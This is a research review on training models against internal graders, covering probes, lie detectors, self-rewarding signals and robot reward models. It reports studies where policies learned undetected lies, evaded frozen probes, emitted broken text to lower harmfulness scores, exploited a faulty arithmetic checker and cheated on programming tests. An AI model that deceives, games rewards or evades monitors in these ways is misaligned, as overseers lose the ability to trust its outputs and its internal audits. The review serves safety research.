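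With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise the average score minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point π₀. This quantity equals

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the best possible policy is π\* itself. For the three captions, it gives:

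| | Correct caption | Cat caption | List | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.63 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 1.01 |
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 1.87 |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | under 1% | 98% | 2.96 |

Weakening the penalty always raises the average score, but the share of correct captions peaks near β = 1 and then collapses as the penalty weakens further. A developer who watched only the score would not notice this drop.

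The collapse is fast because one output's advantage over another grows exponentially with the gap in their scores divided by β. The list outscores the correct caption by 2 points, which multiplies its relative probability by e², or about 7, when β is 1. When β is 0.25, the factor is e⁸, or about 3,000, which takes the list from 60 times rarer than the correct caption to about 50 times more common. A test on 100 of the original captions would include the list only about once, so the grader would look almost perfect.

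Best-of-N can go wrong in the same way. It selects the sample with the highest score, by however small a margin, so it selects the list whenever the list is among the samples. The selected caption is correct 94% of the time with five samples, 53% with 64, and 8% with 256.

Real training rarely reaches the optimum in the table, because it stops after a limited number of steps and a policy that never writes the list can't be rewarded for it. The result therefore depends on how widely the policy explores as well as on the strength of the penalty.

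### A robot that scored higher and did worse

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested an internal score on Octo-Base, a robot policy, in simulation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The score came from sparse-autoencoder features of the policy's hidden states. These features looked like a reasonable grader because they varied with the task and its phase and were associated with success in a small pilot.

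The study then used the features to choose among candidate action sequences, without training the policy. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in one of four episodes. Octo's normal procedure succeeded in all four, and the study's sampler succeeded in three.

Choosing candidates at random, or by random features, also succeeded in one of four episodes. The features did no worse than chance, so the drop may come from reranking the actions at all rather than from following a misleading score. Four episodes are also too few to distinguish reliably between one success and three. The result does show that raising the score of features that correlate with success can fail to improve performance.

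### Training against frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) compares a frozen grader with one that keeps adapting. In both cases, the gradient runs through a probe on the policy's own hidden states.

Libon and colleagues began with two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers hadn't trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the update lowered the probe's harmfulness score. One set of runs kept the probes frozen, while another continued training them after every model update.

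To measure behaviour separately, Libon and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer really helps with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. It fell substantially with refitted probes. The checkpoints they selected kept at least 95% of the original average on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as continuing to fit the old one.

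A model can satisfy a frozen probe by shifting all its hidden states past the probe's cutoff, but refitting the probe soon corrects for the shift. The model can then satisfy the probe only by writing less harmful text or by making harmful and harmless text hard for any such probe to separate.

Libon and colleagues found little sign of the latter. Fresh linear probes fitted on the models trained against refitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out examples, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Fresh probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes, so a developer could have discovered the problem by fitting one.

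However, these tests used stored texts with known labels, not answers the trained models wrote. It is also not entirely clear what the probes detect. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model reinterpreted "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe. A fresh probe rated the recipe harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues see this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. The scores would also fit a probe that responds partly to dangerous subjects. Such a probe could keep a high AUROC without tracking whether the model is helping someone who wants to do harm.

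### What the models did instead of refusing

The models with refitted probes almost never learned to refuse, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. Some answers moved to a harmless topic, as with the recipe, and others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Many were broken, especially those from Mistral. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model announced a strategy and then counted upwards from 1.

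The probe doesn't score a clear refusal above a broken answer, since neither is harmful. The KL penalty did little to prevent broken answers, because it applied only to ordinary requests. So even when the model's answers really are less harmful, a lower harmfulness score can hide a shift toward broken answers that most developers would not want.

Training on the probes still had an advantage over training on outputs alone when labels were scarce. With the same small set of labelled pairs, it made Mistral less harmful than DPO did for the same loss of ability. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were about equal.

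Honesty training avoided the broken text. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against refitted probes for dishonesty. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. In one test, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model made up whistleblowers and hidden records, while a trained version insisted that the animal was real.

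These figures are somewhat inflated, because Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest honesty on the same 100 prompts. The rise to 0.75 is too large for that choice to explain, but the rise to 0.63 is less certain. Fresh probes again detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of the kind used to train them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. Training the model wasn't the main reason for this gap, since a probe on the original model reached only 0.73 on MASK. Because of the gap, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that a probe could audit the behaviour that improved.

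### Lie detectors in preference learning

A probe can also influence training earlier, by helping to determine which answers count as better. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset for this purpose of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's assistant can see from an internal log that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

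The lie detector was a linear probe on the hidden states of the original Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the data. Cundy and Gleave simulated a cheap labeller who believes lies and a careful one who reviews whatever the detector flags. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. With these scores, the simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

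They then trained the model on the resulting preferences in two ways. One was DPO, which learns from the stored pairs. The other was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy samples several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The scores for GRPO came from a separate reward model that had learned the labeller's preferences. Three of the trained models show how much the outcome varied:

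| Training method | Lies in the data that the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change was abrupt. Once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive. Lying at random would not have raised the policy's reward. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, while a truthful answer scores 1. The policy must have found the particular lies that the detector missed, much as training in the caption example finds the list.

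The KL penalty also mattered, as the caption example suggests. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero. With a weak penalty (β below 0.05), about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting every answer followed one template. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference, probably because the reward model had been trained on too few undetected lies to score them highly.

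DPO was safer here because the policy never received feedback on its own answers, so it had trouble learning which lies the detector would miss. The policy's deception rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The detector read the original model's hidden states throughout, so the policy must have evaded it through the text. Even when a grader reads only the output, a policy can learn to write text that the grader misjudges.

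The detector scored many of the deceptive answers just below the cutoff used in training, but still much higher than truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught many of them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labelled data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. These figures use a stricter cutoff for flagging a lie than the labelling did, so the detector might have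 caught some of these lies at the labelling cutoff.

The improvement with size was clear only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies for Llama, or 90% for Qwen. With weaker detectors, the incentives should have made larger models more deceptive, because larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. But larger models already told fewer lies after the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point. A developer who let the policy move further from it might not see the same trend.

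Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed the careful labeller and gave every flagged answer a low score. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, the rate of undetected lies was roughly 10 to 20%, about the same as with the labeller. This would save much expert time, but it also punishes truthful answers that the detector flags by mistake.

The detector often flagged truthful answers as lies when it had learned from different data from the model. When trained on MASK examples and set to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers for the Qwen models. In another test, the detector learned from answers written by other companies' models, while the training data came from the model itself. When set to catch nearly all lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

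Refitting the detector on the trained policy's hidden states hardly changed the rate of undetected lies, although refitting had helped in the harmfulness experiment. The two results are compatible because refitting corrects for hidden states that have moved, but can't do much about a lie that the detector would have missed from the beginning.

Both lie-detector studies are simpler than real preference training. They only compared true answers with lies, and they used formulas as labellers. Real labellers would also compare two honest answers of different quality, so the exact detection rate at which deception becomes dominant could be quite different.

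### Why the hallucination probes kept working

Prasad and colleagues' reward probes still worked after training, both for choosing corrections and when run on the trained policy's hidden states. They attribute this largely to running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the policy could raise its score only by changing the text it wrote.

The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because the policies evaded the lie detectors even though those also read an unchanged model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum post from August 2026, suggested that the results depend on how easily the policy can find an honest way to score well. With the hallucination probes, a model can often earn reward by correcting a claim when it knows the right answer and withdrawing it when it doesn't. In the lie-detector experiments, an undetected lie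 earned more reward than the truth, so the incentive to deceive remained even with a good detector.

The post contrasts the hallucination result with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded a model for producing harmful text that scored low on a probe, a reward no honest answer could earn. About 30% of the probe evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so training had changed the model's hidden states as well as its text, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

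Prasad and colleagues also checked readability and relevance separately, so a nonsensical correction would receive little reward even if the probe scored it highly. The harmfulness experiment had no such check, which helps explain why it produced broken text.

Prasad and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model can change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. Their experiment doesn't test this, because changing the representations would not have increased the policy's reward. The probes also might not work on the trained policy's hidden states, since ordinary training can make a probe fail. The forum post describes an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to cheat on programming tests. The reward didn't include a probe, yet the AUROC of general deception probes fell from nearly perfect to between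 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on signals from a model's internals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a commentator on AI, called such training "the most forbidden technique". As Libon and colleagues describe this position, developers should never use interpretability signals for training, because a model may learn to evade auditors' tools without behaving any better.

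Part of the objection is that if a dishonesty probe stops firing after a developer trains against it, the developer can't tell why from the probe's score. The model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped detecting dishonesty. A developer with no other measure of harmfulness would have mistaken Libon and colleagues' frozen-probe runs for a success.

Libon and colleagues nevertheless think the categorical version is wrong, since refitted probes improved behaviour and fresh probes could still read the hidden states. They agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in February 2026 that the method's benefits and risks deserve more empirical research. Nanda was not arguing that developers can already use it safely.

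*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* makes the related argument that all alignment training relies on some imperfect measure, whether it is based on the model's answers, its written reasoning or its hidden states, and that there is no reason to rule out any of these in advance. Instead, the developer should hold back some measures that are not correlated with the one used in training. By this standard, a probe in the reward is acceptable if other ways of checking the model remain.

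The post also cites a programming experiment in which a model could tamper with its own tests. A penalty based on a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated the cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise obtained honest policies when both the KL penalty and the probe penalty were strong enough, without reducing performance on the programming tasks. Given these results, it is hard to defend an absolute ban on such training by claiming that it never works.

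Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination study, has made the most ambitious case for using interpretability in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that naively sending the gradient through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It proposes methods that avoid "fighting backprop", which means trying to block something the training data strongly rewards. If the data requires a concept and the developer keeps deleting one representation of it, the model will learn another. Goodfire's main example of a better approach is running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model.

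Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to preserve an independent check. This is sensible, but it depends on the two sets failing for different reasons. They might share blind spots from the start, or training against one might degrade both. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors are correlated between probes on different models, which is a reason to expect at least shared blind spots.

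According to the forum post, probes have one advantage over tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. A developer can keep some probes out of the reward, such as those that read other layers or were trained on other data, whereas monitors of written reasoning all read the same text. If training moves the evidence out of that text, they all lose it. But using a probe in the reward also changes what the model writes, so it might weaken these monitors even though the probe never reads the text.

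Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells a model-training platform and has reproduced the hallucination method on it. But in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, the company acknowledges that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today.

Refitting is the hardest case for both sides of the dispute, because it produced the best behaviour in Libon and colleagues' experiments, but each refit also trains the model against another probe that could read the same property. Over a long run, this might make the property hard for any linear probe to find, as happened in Fel and colleagues' toy network. Libon and colleagues saw no such loss after 30 to 50 steps on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A run of thousands of steps would do more to settle the dispute than another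 short one.

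## What feedback from outside the model adds

An internal grader can pass on only what the model already contains, even if the policy never learns to hack it. The grader's score depends on its fixed weights and its input, so training on that score can only shift probability among outputs the model could already produce. If this argument is right, a model needs outside feedback to learn anything new.

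### Why a closed loop adds no information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state the argument formally. Let X be what the model should learn, such as the right answers to a set of questions, and let P_t be its weights after t rounds of training. If the model writes and scores its own training data with no other signal about X, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X).

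Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Processing can preserve or lose information about X but can't create it. Random sampling can't create it either, because the randomness is independent of X.

When the grader is a frozen part of the model, the inequality limits the whole model rather than just the policy. Training on a vision encoder's score can teach the language model to use evidence it had ignored, but the whole model already contained that evidence.

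The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to use information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that by this reasoning AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although it reached superhuman strength at board games from their rules alone. The rules determine which moves are best, but finding those moves takes enormous computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reconciles the two views by explaining that more computation can improve access to information but cannot yield more information than the inputs contain.

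The limit therefore matters little in mathematics, where the answers follow from axioms, but much more for facts such as a person's date of birth, which no computation can recover if the model has no record of it. AlphaZero also received an exact result for every game, because the rules determine who has won, whereas an internal grader's judgments are not guaranteed to be correct.

### New inputs, outside labels and rare answers

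Developers train on new photographs and documents, which bring information the model never had, so the assumption behind the inequality doesn't hold. A model that describes photographs of a million new kitchens, with scores from its own encoder, could learn that cats rarely sleep on kitchen tables. But the new information affects the score only through the frozen encoder. If the encoder gives red and blue kettles the same vectors, scoring descriptions of more kettles won't help the model tell the two colors apart.

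A new document can do more if the developer uses part of it as an answer key, for example by rewarding a model for correctly predicting the next words of an unlabelled text. He et al. count this as an external reward because the text contains the answer.

A probe's labels may also come from outside the model, as Gemini's labels did for the hallucination probes, and these can add new information. But the labels add nothing new after the probe's training ends. If an athlete breaks a record after that, neither the old labels nor the model's hidden states contain the new figure.

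A developer may not care whether an ability is new, as long as the model uses it. A right answer that turns up once in 64 attempts is little use to someone who asks once, so making it common is a gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, 23.5% of the model's sampled answers to these problems were right, and it solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that some successes in so many attempts may be accidents.

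External feedback often has the same effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with checkable rewards. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for factual questions, where reinforcement learning made facts easier to recall but added few new ones.

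Much of the difference between internal and external feedback is in which of the model's existing answers each makes more common, but there are exceptions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on an early checkpoint raised both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on outside data raised success on some tasks from zero to as much as 67.2%.

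### When a model rewards its own confidence

In a March 2026 study, He and colleagues trained models without labelled answers. They divide the rewards used in this kind of training into intrinsic and external. Intrinsic rewards come from the policy's confidence in an answer or from agreement among several of its answers. External rewards come from unlabelled data or from tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The intrinsic rewards in their study change with the policy, so they differ from the score of a frozen component.

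With a voting reward, the policy answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns 1. If the most common answer has probability p, the best policy for that round's reward gives it probability

p′ = p e^{1/β} / (p e^{1/β} + 1 − p),

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. This is always higher than p. He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds push the probability towards 1, provided the most common answer stays the same and each update makes progress. They call this sharpening. On four mathematics problems, the probability of the most common answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

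Suppose a model answers two questions about the kitchen photograph. Asked what is on the table, it answers "kettle" 50% of the time, which is right. Asked what colour the kettle is, it answers "blue" 50% of the time and "red", the right answer, 30% of the time. With β at 1, and with each round starting from the policy that the last one produced, voting gives:

| | Before training | After one round | After three rounds |
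|---|---|---|---|
| "Kettle" (right) | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| "Blue" (wrong) | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| "Red" (right) | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 45% | 49% |

Training corrects the first answer but reinforces the error in the second. Average accuracy still rises, so a developer tracking only that figure would see steady progress. Training with an answer key would instead have raised "red" from 30% to 90% in three rounds, even though the model was already giving that answer some of the time.

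In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, training with the voting reward matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They tried five intrinsic rewards and varied four training settings, and nearly every run eventually declined. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

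The form of collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. The decline was slowest with voting and with self-certainty, which rewards sharply peaked probabilities. In some settings, training with self-certainty did not collapse, but it hardly improved accuracy either.

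To examine the early gains, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

Training on one problem can still change the answers to others. He et al. trained a larger Qwen mathematics model on the 30 problems from AIME 2024, using majority votes in place of the correct answers. The trained model averaged 68.1% on those problems, while a vote among 1,024 of the original model's answers scored 50.8%. If the model had converged on its original majority answer to every problem, it could not have beaten that vote. The majority answer must therefore have changed on some problems, presumably because practice on others helped.

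### What determines when training collapses

He et al. conclude that the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, determines when collapse occurs. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match those an answer key would give. Seven models trained with settings that hasten collapse took between 14 and 195 steps to reach it. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key.

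Training settings also affect stability, and by more than this conclusion suggests. With 32 sampled answers per problem, the main model collapsed within 180 steps, but with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The evidence better supports the claim that some models consistently stay stable longer than others, since their ranking remained roughly the same when the settings changed.

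### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

He and colleagues obtained steadier gains on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take search to find but can be checked with arithmetic alone. The model wrote solutions and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether they were correct. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. They then recovered, with more than half of the rewards correct, and the true success rate kept rising.

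An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them. He et al. class this reward as external because it exploits the ease of checking, but the verdicts came from the model being trained rather than from a program or another model.

Self-verification can fail badly when checking is harder. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. An outside model, DeepSeek-R1, had turned each prompt into a checklist, and a verifier judged each item. The researchers then measured compliance with IFEval, a benchmark that a program scores:

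| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The changing policy itself | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Program that checks the rules | 200 | 87.2% |

When the policy graded itself, it could earn more reward by approving more of its own answers, and its compliance fell by 19 points. Freezing the grader prevented the policy from increasing its reward this way, but the policy learned nothing useful from the frozen grader. Grading by the two outside models, with the same checklists, raised the score by 8 to 10 points.

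Dash and colleagues also improved self-verification by training the verifier on labelled examples and penalising it for approving failed answers. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, and its labelled examples were a form of outside feedback.

### What carries over to a frozen grader

The frozen verifier in that experiment was a copy of the whole model and gave its verdicts as text. A probe might have done better, as probes on Gemma did better than Gemma's written grades. But the experiment does separate the grader's lack of knowledge from its tendency to change with the policy, two problems that He and colleagues' study combines.

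Freezing the grader can solve the problem of a grader that changes along with the policy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) compared training on votes from the changing policy with training on votes collected in advance from a stored copy of the starting model. On a hard set of problems, performance with the changing votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The model then began to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which guarantees that its votes agree. Training with the stored votes was much more stable and reached about the same performance. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) draws the same distinction for image generation, where a policy can exploit a locked grader but cannot change it.

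Too much training on a fixed reward can still ruin a policy. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the votes, and then made 1,024 updates without sampling any new answers. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

With a frozen component as the grader, training still tends to make a wrong answer more common wherever the grader scores it above the right one. The results on when training collapses don't apply directly, because they come from rewards that change with the policy. The proof that training converges on the majority answer doesn't apply directly either, because a frozen encoder or probe may give its highest score to an answer that the policy rarely gives. If it scored "red" above "blue" in the kitchen example, training could correct the policy much as an answer key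 would.

### Cost, delay and imperfect outside graders

External feedback can supply what the model lacks, but it is often slow and expensive. In robot training, someone has to wait until an attempt ends to see whether it succeeded, and the result doesn't show which movement went wrong. In the *CRITICHACK* experiments (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a single training run included 5,040 attempts. Developers use learned reward models so that people don't have to label every attempt.

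Those models also make mistakes. When GPT-OSS-120B judged whole responses in Dash and colleagues' study, it approved only 55% of the responses that met every requirement. When it judged one requirement at a time, it recognised 86% of the requirements that had been met. It was still a useful teacher, which shows that an external grader can help without being very accurate.

Outside feedback does not always work better than an internal grader. In some of the tests on captions and image generation, a model's own components did about as well as outside graders.

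### Two robots' worth of success and failure

Luo and colleagues show how an external grader can teach a policy the right behaviour and a wrong one together. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores images of an attempt against the instruction. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the one above it in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

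| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last change, +1.6, is within the margin of error. The simulator's record was the ground truth, so the wrong drawer earned no credit. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and only to 10.0% with the simulator's reward.

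Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures was 0.85 beforehand, but most of the failures were attempts that got nowhere and were easy to reject. The mistake that mattered most in training was confusing wrong-drawer failures with successes, and Robometer's AUROC for telling those apart was 0.54, barely better than chance.

Robometer did not even have to prefer the wrong drawer. If training is gentle, the frequency p(c) of an outcome c changes according to

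∂ log p(c) / ∂(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r],

so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were therefore well above average, and both grew at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but could stack a decoy instead. The two cubes competed directly, so Luo and colleagues compared the reward for stacking the decoy with the reward for stacking the right cube. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would encourage the mistake in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks then rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The comparison gave the right prediction in all nine studies across both tasks, and seven of those predictions came before training. Each prediction required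 labels for 120 to 512 attempts.

Luo and colleagues then fixed the reward without changing Robometer. After each attempt, they used the simulator to return every object the instruction did not name to its original place, and had Robometer score new images of the scene. A wrongly opened drawer now appeared as it had at the start, so it earned little reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

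Robometer was frozen and separate from the policy throughout, but neither property prevented the hacking. Evidence from the simulator that corrected Robometer's particular mistake did help. This explanation of the hacking depends only on the scores, so an internal grader that gave the wrong drawer an above-average score would likely cause the same problem.

### When a program can check the answer

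A program can give exact feedback, but only on what it checks. In a small 2026 experiment posted on an online forum, the author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. The checker accepted both the right answer and the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

At first the model never found this loophole. The author then made the sums longer, put the wrong total in the prompt as a hint and added an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

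A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt caught every copy, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also gave no useful early warning, with an AUROC of 0.565 before the model had written anything.

The author next required at least four lines of working, to see whether the model would learn a disguised version of the hack that would be harder to spot in the text. The model didn't learn one, and its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment therefore never tested a probe on a disguised hack, where it might be most useful. The author also used the probe only to detect cheating, not as part of the reward, and relied on single runs of one very small model.

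Programs can also help by controlling what enters training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a model that writes coding tasks for itself and then solves them. Removing the gate that decided which tasks entered training caused irreversible collapse, regardless of the reward. No comparable program can check most claims in a biography or a description of a photograph, so an internal grader could help more there.
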